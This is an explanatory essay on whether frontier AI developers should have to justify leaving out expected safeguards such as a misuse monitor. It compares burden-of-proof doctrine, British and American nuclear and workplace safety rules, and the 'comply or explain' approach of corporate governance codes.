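# Who bears the burden of justifying omitted safety measures in frontier AI

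## What it means to bear the burden of justifying a missing safeguard

The burden of justification is the duty to give adequate reasons for a choice, and whoever bears it loses the argument if they give none. When an AI developer leaves out a safety measure that others expected, the question is whether the developer has to explain why the measure is unnecessary or someone else has to show that it is necessary.

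Suppose a company is a week away from releasing a new model. Its own tests suggest that the model can help a competent attacker find and exploit software flaws. Outside researchers expected the company to run a monitor that would flag and block such attempts in users' conversations, but the company has decided to release the model without one. Its engineers think the monitor would catch little that their other measures miss. The researchers disagree, and nobody has data that would settle the disagreement.

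The company in this example works on frontier AI, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. The monitor is a mitigation, or safeguard, which is a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. Frontier AI companies usually have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards follow. These frameworks typically contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and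 work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The company publishes a system card with the model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. A reader who wonders why the monitor is missing would look there first. The card may or may not include an omission rationale, a written statement of why an expected safeguard is absent. The rule the company works under determines whether it owes anyone this statement and whether the statement has to be any good.

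### Producing reasons, persuading, and the standard of proof

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) separates two duties that lawyers call the "burden of proof". The party with the burden of production must present evidence. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is closely balanced.

The case shows that the second duty can decide the outcome. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities thought the school district's plan for him was inadequate and wanted the district to pay for a private school. After a three-day hearing, an administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

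The Supreme Court put the burden of persuasion back on the parents because they were the party asking for something. The district still could not keep silent, because federal law already obliged schools to open their records to parents, and Congress had recently required schools to explain disputed decisions in writing, including the options they had considered and rejected. A rule for AI developers could likewise require the company to publish an omission rationale for the monitor without requiring it to convince anybody.

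The standard of proof, meaning how convincing the case must be, is a separate matter from who must make it. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how strong a state's evidence must be before it can commit a person to a mental hospital indefinitely. American courts use roughly three levels: more likely than not, clear and convincing, and beyond a reasonable doubt. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the choice among them allocates the risk of error between the two sides. A company that must show that its monitor is probably unnecessary has a much easier task than one that must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. A government can also impose a burden without stating the standard. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A developer in that position knows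 that it must persuade the government but not how much evidence it needs.

A court must decide a case even when the evidence is poor. Burden-of-proof rules determine which party bears the consequences of an unproven fact (*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, 2025). Releasing a model forces a similar decision, because the model will go out either with a given safeguard, such as a monitor, or without it. The default determines whether the safeguard is included when nobody has given adequate reasons either way, and it can be set in two basic ways. Under a reasons-for-adoption rule, the developer has to add a safeguard only after someone has shown that it is needed. Under a reasons-for-omission rule, the developer has to add the safeguard unless it can justify leaving it out.

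### Four arrangements

Actual rules take more forms than these two. Four arrangements show the range, from the lightest burden on the developer to the heaviest.

| Arrangement | Who must give reasons | What happens if the reasons fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of need | The regulator, for each safeguard it wants | The developer may leave the safeguard out |
| Danger trigger | Whoever claims that the model has crossed a threshold, usually the developer's own testers | The developer owes no extra safeguard |
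| Explained omission | The developer, for each expected safeguard it leaves out | The safeguard goes in, provided someone has the power to insist |
| Safety-case gate | The developer, for the system as a whole | The developer may not proceed |

Under a danger trigger, someone must still give reasons for adopting a safeguard, but they only have to show that the model has reached a certain level of ability, because the company has agreed in advance that this level calls for certain safeguards. OpenAI followed this pattern with Astra. It gathered evidence, concluded that the model had reached the threshold, and accepted that stronger safeguards were due. The weakness of this rule is that a model stays below the threshold by default if nobody has tested it hard.

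Allowing a developer to omit a safeguard if it explains why resembles "comply or explain", a corporate governance rule under which a company may depart from a provision if it publishes its reasons. The burden is heavier if a regulator can reject a bad explanation, because the developer then has to persuade the regulator rather than just publish something.

The safety-case gate takes its name from a document that regulators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites have long required. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and adds that the argument must be defensible. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and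 decision-makers, such as a board or a regulator, receive it before they decide. All three assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that its system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to do such harm, supports this with test results and reports from outside attackers hired to probe the model, and states the conditions under which the argument holds. If the model later improves beyond a set margin, the developer needs a new case.

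A safety case concerns outcomes, so the company in the opening example could pass the gate without having the monitor or discussing it, if it could show in another way that the risk was acceptable. The gate is the most demanding of the four arrangements overall, but explained omission may provide more information about any particular missing safeguard.

There is also some doubt about how well safety cases work. Critics quoted by Buhl and colleagues think safety cases create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way. OpenAI has begun to draft guidelines for safety cases in training, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star".

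American legislators have so far preferred lighter requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills won little support, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law.

### A worked example

To illustrate the effect of a default, suppose that the monitor costs $10 million and that the attack it guards against would do $5 billion of damage. Suppose also that experts' estimates of how much the monitor would lower the probability of the attack range from 0.01 to 1 percentage point. The expected benefit is the reduction in probability multiplied by the damage, so it ranges from $0.5 million to $50 million.

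The monitor is worth its cost if it cuts the probability by more than $10 million divided by $5 billion, or 0.2 percentage points, which is well inside the range of estimates. Averaging the estimates does not help much, because the result depends on the method. If every value in the range is equally likely, the mean cut is about 0.5 points and the expected benefit is about $25 million, well above the cost. If instead the cut is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 points as between 0.1 and 1, the mean falls to about 0.215 points and the benefit to $10.7 million, barely above the cost. Nothing in the experts' estimates favors either method.

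The two rules lead to opposite outcomes on the same evidence because they set different defaults. Under a reasons-for-adoption rule, the outside researchers must show that the cut exceeds 0.2 points. They can't, so the company releases the model without the monitor. Under a reasons-for-omission rule, the company must show that the cut is smaller than 0.2 points. It can't do that either, so it has to add the monitor.

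The default settles a decision only when the break-even point falls within the range of honest disagreement. Every estimate would justify the monitor if it cost $100,000, and none would if it cost $100 million. The Supreme Court similarly observed in *Schaffer* that very few cases end with the evidence evenly balanced. That is less reassuring for frontier AI, where Schuett and colleagues start from the premise that the risks are poorly understood and rapidly changing. The default will settle more decisions as the range of estimates widens.

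One way to choose a default is to compare the two possible mistakes. If the company omits the monitor and the true cut was 1 point, society gives up $50 million of expected benefit to save $10 million, a net loss of $40 million. If the company installs it and the true cut was 0.01 points, the net loss is $9.5 million. Wrongly omitting the monitor is therefore about four times as costly as wrongly installing it. If one of the two extreme estimates must be right, installing the monitor is the better bet when the high estimate has more than about a 19% chance of being true.

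The Court in *Addington* reasoned similarly. It held that a person facing commitment should not share the risk of error equally with the state when an error could harm that person significantly more than it could harm the state.

The comparison reverses if installing the monitor delays the release and the delay brings its full cost to $40 million. A wrong omission then costs $10 million and a wrong installation $39.5 million, so the high estimate would need about an 80% chance of being true to justify installing the monitor. Unequal costs of error therefore support a safeguard default only where the safeguard is cheap relative to the harm it might prevent. It also matters which mistake people can correct later, since the company can switch off a useless monitor next month but nobody can undo a successful attack.

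### Arguments over placing the burden on developers

The most common argument for placing the burden on developers is that they know more about their models than regulators do, and so should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind several otherwise different proposals, from safety cases to markets in which developers must buy compliance services. American courts recognize a similar principle of fairness, that a litigant should not have to establish facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary".

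The Supreme Court thought this was the parents' most plausible argument in *Schaffer* but rejected it because Congress had addressed the imbalance in information directly. Parents could see the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation at public expense. Lawmakers could similarly give regulators access to AI models and test results while leaving the burden of persuasion on the regulators. Buhl and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because expertise is concentrated in the companies and some of what their staff know is tacit and hard to pass on even where the law requires disclosure.

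Incentives give a second reason. In the example above, the company pays the full $10 million for the monitor, but most of the $5 billion in damage would fall on other people. If the company expects to bear a tenth of the damage, it breaks even only if the monitor cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, which is more than even the highest estimate. It would therefore leave the monitor out whichever expert it believed. Schuett and colleagues likewise assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. The default also affects who looks for evidence, because a company that wins whenever the evidence is thin has little reason to pay for better tests.

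Advocates also appeal to precedent. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), developers and manufacturers already carry the burden of proof in high-risk industries with mature risk management. *Regulating AI* (2026) connects the idea to the precautionary principle, which shifts the burden to those who promote a technology. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls for oversight before release and argues that liability after harm has occurred is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse.

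Requiring developers to justify missing safeguards also has drawbacks. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the cost of managing risk well, which is new only to developers who were not already doing so, from the cost of documenting it, which falls on everyone. The requirement also delays a model's release, which forfeits whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. And writing rationales for omissions can take up time that a safety team would otherwise spend on safeguards. The Court noted a similar tradeoff in *Schaffer*, where a single hearing cost a school district roughly $8,000 to $12,000 and the statute did not specify whether extra money should go to litigation or to teaching.

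The more difficult objection is that the developer may have to prove a negative. No number of tests can show that a model will never help anyone do serious harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which recommends that developers carry the burden, concedes that safety cases for general-purpose models may be hard to design because the models' many capabilities interact. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems. If the standard is strict enough, a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban. Some people would accept that result. According to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), many employees of the two companies no longer believe that their strongest internal models can be safely released.

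*Addington* suggests a way to meet the objection without moving the burden. The Court refused to make the state prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never succeed. It kept the burden on the state but chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence. A regulator could similarly ask the company for good evidence that the monitor would add little, rather than proof that no attack will happen. That seems the better response where the developer holds most of the evidence, though the regulator would still have the difficult task of deciding how much evidence is enough.

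### Five questions for every case

Rules that look alike on paper can differ a great deal in use, so it helps to put the same five questions to each of them:

1. What is the default?
2. Who must give reasons?
3. Who reads them?
4. What happens if they are poor?
5. Did they change what anyone did?

A proposal from the end of November 2026 shows why the first two are not enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to show that enough safeguards are in place before passing each capability threshold. The default is therefore to stop, and the developer must justify continuing. But the post names no one to check compliance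 and no consequence for ignoring the limits, and without these, developers would decide for themselves whether their safeguards are enough.

The fifth question is the hardest to answer. Courts have applied standards of proof for centuries, yet the U.S. Supreme Court admitted in 1979 that it knew of no directly relevant empirical studies of how jurors understand them, and that their true effect on decisions might be unknowable. The effect of a reasons-for-omission rule is similarly hard to measure. If a company installs the monitor under such a rule, the rule made a difference only if the company would otherwise have left the monitor out.

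## Workplace safety and nuclear regulation: two opposite defaults

Safety regulators faced the question of who must justify an omitted precaution long before AI developers did. In Britain, an employer that leaves out a precaution must be able to show that adding it was not reasonably practicable. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must usually show that a new precaution is worth its cost before imposing it on an existing power plant. The American workplace regulator must show that workers face a significant risk before it tightens a limit on a toxic substance. Both countries have had these rules for decades, so some of their effects are visible.

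### The British duty

The British test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a widow sued the state-owned coal company after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed her husband, a miner. The company had a legal duty to keep the roadway secure unless that was not reasonably practicable. Under the test Lord Justice Asquith described, the owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

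Parliament later used the same phrase for employers in general in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. When a prosecutor charges an employer with failing to do what was reasonably practicable, under section 40 "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Under the House of Lords' decision in *R v Chargot* (2008), the prosecution must first prove that the work exposed people to a real risk, but it does not usually have to prove which precaution the employer should have taken.

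This is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, and an employer challenged it in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), usually cited as *R v Davies*. The employer argued that it should bear only the burden of production and that the prosecution should bear the burden of persuasion. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Henderson Chambers' *The reverse burden of proof in health and safety prosecutions* (2021), the court conceded "some inroad into the presumption of innocence" but held that the accused must prove the point on the balance of probability. The judges noted that employers choose to go into business and control the work. They also thought that an employer would know why it had done no more, while a prosecutor might struggle to find out. A later challenge, *R v AH Ltd* (2021), did not change the rule.

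Most disputes never reach a court. At nuclear sites, an inspector from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) usually reviews the operator's reasons. In ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), where ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the test is essentially what more the operator could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do it. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant. For familiar hazards, inspectors start from "relevant good practice", the controls that normally reduce a similar risk far enough. An operator may depart from good practice if it can show that the result is equivalent or better.

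The British system therefore requires operators to give reasons for omitting a safety measure, and the regulator can reject those reasons. This rule is easiest to apply where an industry already agrees on good practice. For novel hazards, ONR treats existing practice as only a starting point and expects the operator to argue the case in more detail. A frontier AI developer would often have to make that more detailed case.

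No court has put a number on "gross". ONR cites John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Locke suggested at a public inquiry that costs might have to exceed benefits by a factor of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public, and around ten for higher risks to the public. HSE (2025) also has employers subtract any savings, such as lower spending on replacing damaged plant, from the cost before comparing it with the benefit. ONR regards the test as mainly qualitative and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as sufficient by itself.

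### Two American rules

The NRC's backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations, protects plants already approved for construction or operation. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that the NRC imposes through a new requirement or a new reading of an old one. Before imposing one, the NRC must find that it would substantially increase the overall protection of the public and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. Even a cheap measure can therefore fail if its benefit is small. Applicants for new licenses, by contrast, must satisfy the NRC that their plants meet the existing rules.

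The NRC may not consider costs when a change is necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety that federal law requires. In 1987 an appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could have let the NRC consider costs even in setting that minimum. The NRC reissued the rule so that costs counted only for improvements beyond the minimum, and the court upheld it in 1989. Much therefore depends on where the NRC sets the minimum, because the operator must pay for whatever is needed to reach it, while the NRC must justify requiring anything more.

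The NRC can also skip the cost analysis when enforcing a requirement that already applies, but it may have to justify using this exception too. In 2015 its staff invoked the exception against Exelon, an electricity company, over safety valves at two Illinois plants. Exelon appealed, and in 2016 the agency's most senior staff official sided with the company because the NRC had accepted the plants' approach years earlier.

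The workplace regulator's burden of proof comes from *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Benzene decision. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia, and OSHA's policy for carcinogens was to set the lowest feasible limit unless industry could establish a safe level of exposure. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA had to show that the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

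Stevens gave rough examples of which risks are significant. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be, while a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. The agency did not need scientific certainty, and it could use assumptions that erred toward protecting workers. But it could not make industry prove safety before the agency itself had shown a significant danger.

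OSHA has to prove only that a significant risk exists, and can then require whatever is feasible for the industry. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court held that OSHA did not have to show that the benefits of a limit exceeded its costs. Among the four arrangements above, this is a danger trigger, with the regulator responsible for proving the danger.

### One measure under both tests

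Suppose a safety measure costs £3 million and would avert harm valued at £2 million. Suppose also that British authorities would treat a cost as grossly disproportionate once it exceeds three times the benefit. The operator must install the measure, because it costs only 1.5 times the benefit, and would have to do so at any cost up to £6 million. A regulator that has to pass a plain cost-benefit test cannot require the measure, because the cost exceeds the benefit. Under the backfit rule, the NRC might be unable to require the measure even if it cost £1.5 million, since the NRC would still have to show that the gain in protection was substantial.

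The operator has to pay because British law requires it to spend beyond the break-even point, not because of the default. Everyone agrees on the figures here, whereas in the earlier monitor example the outcome depended on who had to prove a disputed figure.

The burden of proof also matters when the figures are uncertain. If experts put the averted harm anywhere between £0.5 million and £4 million, the British operator cannot show that it is below £1 million, a third of the measure's cost, and the American regulator cannot show that it is above the full cost of £3 million. As with the monitor, the outcome then depends on the default, so the measure is required in Britain but not in the United States.

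British law thus favors safeguards in two separate ways, and a legislature could copy either without the other. For example, it could make AI developers prove that a safeguard would cost more than it was worth, without making them pay for safeguards that clearly cost too much. Placing the burden of proof on the operator is better justified, since the operator usually holds the evidence. Requiring £6 million of spending to avert £2 million of harm makes sense only if the £2 million estimate leaves something out. That may well be true for rare disasters, whose probability and consequences are hard to estimate, but then it might be better to correct the estimate than to multiply it by three.

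### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The American rule faced a hard test after the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Several of its reactors had small containments, the sealed structures meant to hold in radioactive material. When cooling fails in such a reactor, steam and hydrogen raise the pressure, and operators may have to release gas to keep the containment from rupturing. An ordinary vent releases radioactive particles with the gas, while a filtered vent traps most of them by first passing the gas through a material such as water or sand.

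In March 2012 the NRC ordered the 31 American reactors with similar containments to have reliable vents. It treated the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to weigh the costs. The order did not cover filters or require the vents to work after the fuel had started to melt.

The NRC's staff proposed adding both in November 2012 and estimated that a filtered system would cost about $15 million per reactor. They accepted that the plants already met the minimum level of protection, so filters had to pass the ordinary backfit test. The filters failed that test when the staff counted only the benefits they could express in money. The staff recommended them anyway, citing the uncertainty about severe accidents and the value of the containment as a further line of defense if others failed.

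A simplified calculation shows why the filters did not seem worth their cost. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a severe accident each year and will run for 25 more years. Its chance of an accident over that period is about 1 in 2,000. Ignoring discounting, a $15 million filter then pays for itself only if it would avert at least $30 billion of damage in an accident. That threshold falls to $3 billion if accidents are ten times as likely, or if regulators apply a British disproportion factor of ten. Severe accidents are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency well enough to rule out a tenfold error.

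There was also a technical case against filters. A filter on the vent is useless if molten fuel burns through the containment wall and the gas escapes another way. Industry researchers argued that pumping water into the containment could both cool the fuel and trap much of the radioactive material. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards likewise preferred to set a performance goal and let each plant choose how to meet it.

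The commissioners declined to order filters in March 2013. They ordered vents that would work during a severe accident and told the staff to study filtering through rulemaking, a slower process. The staff then found that the risk of fatal cancer from such accidents was already well below the NRC's safety goal, which left little room for a substantial improvement. In August 2015 the Commission ended the rulemaking and kept the 2013 order in place.

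Several European countries had installed filters long before. Sweden had them at all its nuclear plants by the end of the 1980s, after the government set a strict limit on releases from a severe accident, mainly to prevent lasting contamination of land. France, Germany and Switzerland also installed them after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The NRC's staff found that foreign regulators had generally relied on the value of extra layers of defense rather than on cost-benefit analysis.

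The burden of proof explains only part of the contrast. German utilities, for instance, installed filters on the advice of an expert commission rather than under a binding order. But within the NRC the burden plainly mattered. The staff had reasons for filters but could not quantify a large enough benefit, and the default under the backfit rule was to leave the filters out. Whether that was a mistake is still unknown, because none of these American reactors has had a severe accident since.

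### Where the rules stand in 2026

The backfit rule is still the starting point for changes to existing American plants, while the NRC rewrites many of the regulations around it. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations in May 2025, and in March 2026 the agency listed the resulting projects in *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. None has the backfit rule in its title, although many amend the same part of the regulations. One project would rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had reviewed the staff's case for filters.

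The largest proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, came out in July 2026. It would make it harder for the NRC to change a reactor design it has already certified. The NRC can currently order such a change to make plants more alike, but Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the proposal would no longer allow changes for that reason. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in July that the commissioners might review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

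A separate proposal would remove the closest American counterpart to the British duty. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) describes a plan to delete the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" but leave the exposure limits unchanged. NRC officials argue that the open-ended requirement has led to excessive caution at very low doses.

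Britain is reconsidering gross disproportion for similar reasons. In its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton recommended replacing it with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. The idea has some judicial support. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 Supreme Court judgment that called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed the wording that the taskforce adopted.

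In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, UK ministers took a more cautious course. They promised to consult in the summer and then define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of the year. In *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, Wangmo (2026) reported a think-tank assessment that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress by late September. The planned definition concerns how much an operator must spend, and would not move the burden of proof, which section 40 still places on the accused.

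### Costs and results

The main complaint about the British system is that its demands have no natural stopping point. The government compares ONR's target for public exposure from a nuclear site, 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year, with the 2.6 that the average person in Britain receives from all sources. It says such targets lead to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. It also describes safety cases as excessively detailed, and wants operators to write them for their own use instead of having consultants write them "to tick boxes for regulators". If that is accurate, a duty to give reasons has produced many documents that nobody uses to run the plant. World Nuclear News's *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR has since revised its guidance to encourage shorter and clearer arguments, and that its chief executive insists standards will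 not fall.

This evidence comes from a government that wants to build reactors faster, and it does not isolate the effect of the legal test. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence and play down the safety risks. The American approach has not made reactors cheap. The two newest units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion and opened about seven years late.

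The benzene case shows the harm that can come from putting the burden on the regulator. After the Court rejected its limit of 1 part per million, OSHA produced a quantitative estimate of the leukemia risk and issued the same limit in 1987. The decision improved the evidence, but it left workers waiting seven years for an unchanged limit. In a 1989 study in *Environmental Health Perspectives*, Nicholson and Landrigan estimated that exposures above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 additional deaths from leukemia. The wide range reflects the uncertainty of such estimates, but even the low end is a real harm from delay.

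OSHA's delay in regulating benzene was not unusual. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that since 1981 OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard. The office attributed the delays partly to demanding court review and partly to other procedural requirements and changing priorities, so the burden of proof explains only some of them.

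The two systems are hard to judge by their accident rates because Britain and the United States count workplace deaths differently. Britain recorded about 0.42 deaths per 100,000 workers in the year to March 2024, and the United States recorded 3.5 in 2023, roughly eight times the British rate. But the American count includes road crashes and suicides at work, which the British one leaves out. Transport incidents and violence together made up about half of the American deaths. Removing all of them lowers the American rate to about 1.7, but that overcorrects, because Britain does count killings at work and some deaths involving vehicles.

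A large gap remains, but the legal test is only one of many possible causes. A larger share of American workers are in dangerous industries such as logging and oil extraction, and the two countries also differ in how they inspect and punish employers. A fair comparison would need similar workplaces that differed mainly in who had to justify a missing precaution.

Accident rates are even less useful for severe nuclear accidents. If each of about 94 American reactors had a 1 in 50,000 chance of a severe accident per year, the fleet would have one roughly every 530 years on average. A rule that doubled the risk could operate for decades without anyone noticing the increase in the accident record.

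## Comply or explain in corporate governance codes

In British safety law, a regulator or a court can reject an employer's reasons for leaving out a precaution. Companies listed on the London Stock Exchange follow a milder rule, "comply or explain", when they organize their boards. Their shareholders judge whether the published reasons for departing from the governance code are good enough. Britain has used this rule for more than thirty years and many other countries have copied it, so there is a long record of what companies did and how they explained it.

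### How the rule works

The rule goes back to the Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992). The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the stock exchange and the accountancy profession set up the committee in May 1991 because they thought the public had too little confidence in company accounts. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's companies then drew much more attention to its work.

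The committee wrote a code of best practice for boards and chose not to ask Parliament to make it law. It argued that a statute would set only a minimum standard, and that boards would then follow the letter of the rules and not the spirit. Compliance would be voluntary, but every British listed company would have to state whether it complied with the code and give reasons where it did not. The committee expected shareholders to press companies to comply, and it warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not cooperate.

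The committee preferred compliance to explanation. It allowed smaller companies that could not yet comply to give reasons instead, but told them to aim for full compliance.

The FRC now maintains the code. Companies must apply the broad principles in the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), but they may depart from its 41 narrower provisions. Under Provision 19, for example, the chair should step down within nine years of joining the board.

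The duty to explain comes from the listing rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial markets regulator. Under the FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024), a company's annual report must state whether the company complied with every relevant provision throughout the year. If it did not, the report must name the provisions it departed from, give its reasons and, for continuing requirements, say how long the departure lasted. Auditors review parts of this statement before publication, including those on audit committees and internal controls.

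Shareholders then decide how to respond to the company's explanation. Directors should stand for re-election every year, so investors who find an explanation unconvincing can vote against the chair. If at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation on any resolution, the company should say how it will find out why and publish an update within six months. These arrangements are also provisions of the Code, so a company could depart from them if it explained why.

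A company that departs from the code breaks the listing rules if it gives no reasons, but if its reasons are weak, it normally risks only its shareholders' displeasure. In the terms of *Schaffer*, it bears a burden of production before the regulator and a burden of persuasion only before its shareholders. They can replace the directors, but unless they use that power, the company can continue to omit the recommended practice however poor its explanation is.

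### What a good explanation contains

The European Commission tried to define a good explanation in a 2014 recommendation to member states. It said a company should describe how it departed from the code, why, and how it reached the decision internally. If the departure is temporary, the company should say when it expects to comply. If it took another measure instead, it should explain how that measure serves the same purpose.

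The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) gives similar advice. The company should set out the background, give a convincing rationale, consider the risks and what it is doing about them, and say whether and when it intends to comply. The explanation should also be understandable and persuasive as a whole. Unlike the Commission, the FRC asks separately about risks and does not ask how the board reached its decision.

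The AI company that left out its monitor could write an omission rationale on this pattern. The company would name the missing monitor, describe the tests that led its engineers to expect little benefit, and say who approved the decision and whether anyone objected. It would also admit which attacks might get through without the monitor, describe the measures meant to catch them, and state what evidence would make it reconsider. An outside researcher could check much of this, but would have nothing to check if the company said only that it had "decided that a monitor was unnecessary at this time."

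Real explanations are often closer to the second kind. The FRC's guidance reproduces one in which the directors justify a non-independent chair by saying they have determined that the chair leads the board effectively. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) paraphrases another, from a company that had skipped an external board review and said it had used an anonymous questionnaire, which it considered sufficient. The FRC would have liked to know when the last external review took place, why the company did not hold one this time, whether it planned another, and what the questionnaire had found.

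Provision 26 includes some of these demands in its wording. A company without an internal audit function should explain the absence, say how it gets assurance by other means, and describe how this affects its external auditors' work. A stock phrase is harder to use here because the company has to address the consequences of the missing safeguard as well as the reasons for it.

### Provision 29 and the choice of controls

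The main change in the 2024 Code concerns internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent fraud, errors and other failures. Under Provision 29, which applies to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, the board must review its controls every year and declare whether the material ones were effective at the balance sheet date. It must also describe any that were not effective and what it is doing about them.

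Most companies will have to report more than they used to. The FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024* shows that, of 100 companies in 2023, 84 reported that they had reviewed the effectiveness of their controls and 69 reported on the result, but only 27 covered all their material controls. The first declarations under the new provision are due in 2027. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (November 2026) found that 92 of 100 companies had described preparations for it.

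The provision gives companies a lot of discretion, however. According to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, most companies seem to have identified between 30 and 50 material controls, but they need not list them, describe how they tested them or get outside assurance. A company does not have to report a control that failed in June if it fixed the problem by the balance sheet date, unless the failure had already become public.

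The provision requires a company to disclose that a control it chose did not work, but not that it never adopted a control others consider essential. This seriously limits its use as a model for AI safeguards. An AI developer reporting this way would have to disclose a faulty monitor but not a missing one. Somebody other than the developer has to write the list of expected safeguards before an omission counts as a departure.

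### Whether companies comply more

Comply or explain could make companies follow the recommended practices more often, make them explain their departures better, or improve how they are run. The evidence is strongest for increased compliance.

The most detailed study is *Corporate Governance in the UK*, by the London School of Economics economists Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005). It examined 245 large non-financial companies between the end of 1998 and mid-2004, and checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions of the code then in force. Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4% over the period. The share of companies that departed from at least one provision fell from more than 90% to 44%.

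Compliance rose most on provisions that were new to the code. The share of companies that limited directors' contracts to a year's notice rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%. An earlier version of the code had allowed three-year contracts and had not included the senior director provision in the same form. Given the timing, the code probably caused at least part of the change.

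Later figures are similar. Hinks (2015), in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*, quotes the FRC's chairman as saying that 94% of companies in 2014 complied with all the provisions or all but one or two. In *Comply or Explain*, written for the Code's twentieth anniversary, the FRC recalled that in 1992 the same person was commonly both chair and chief executive of a company, but that this had since become highly unusual. It credited the Code with changing practice faster than the law often could have.

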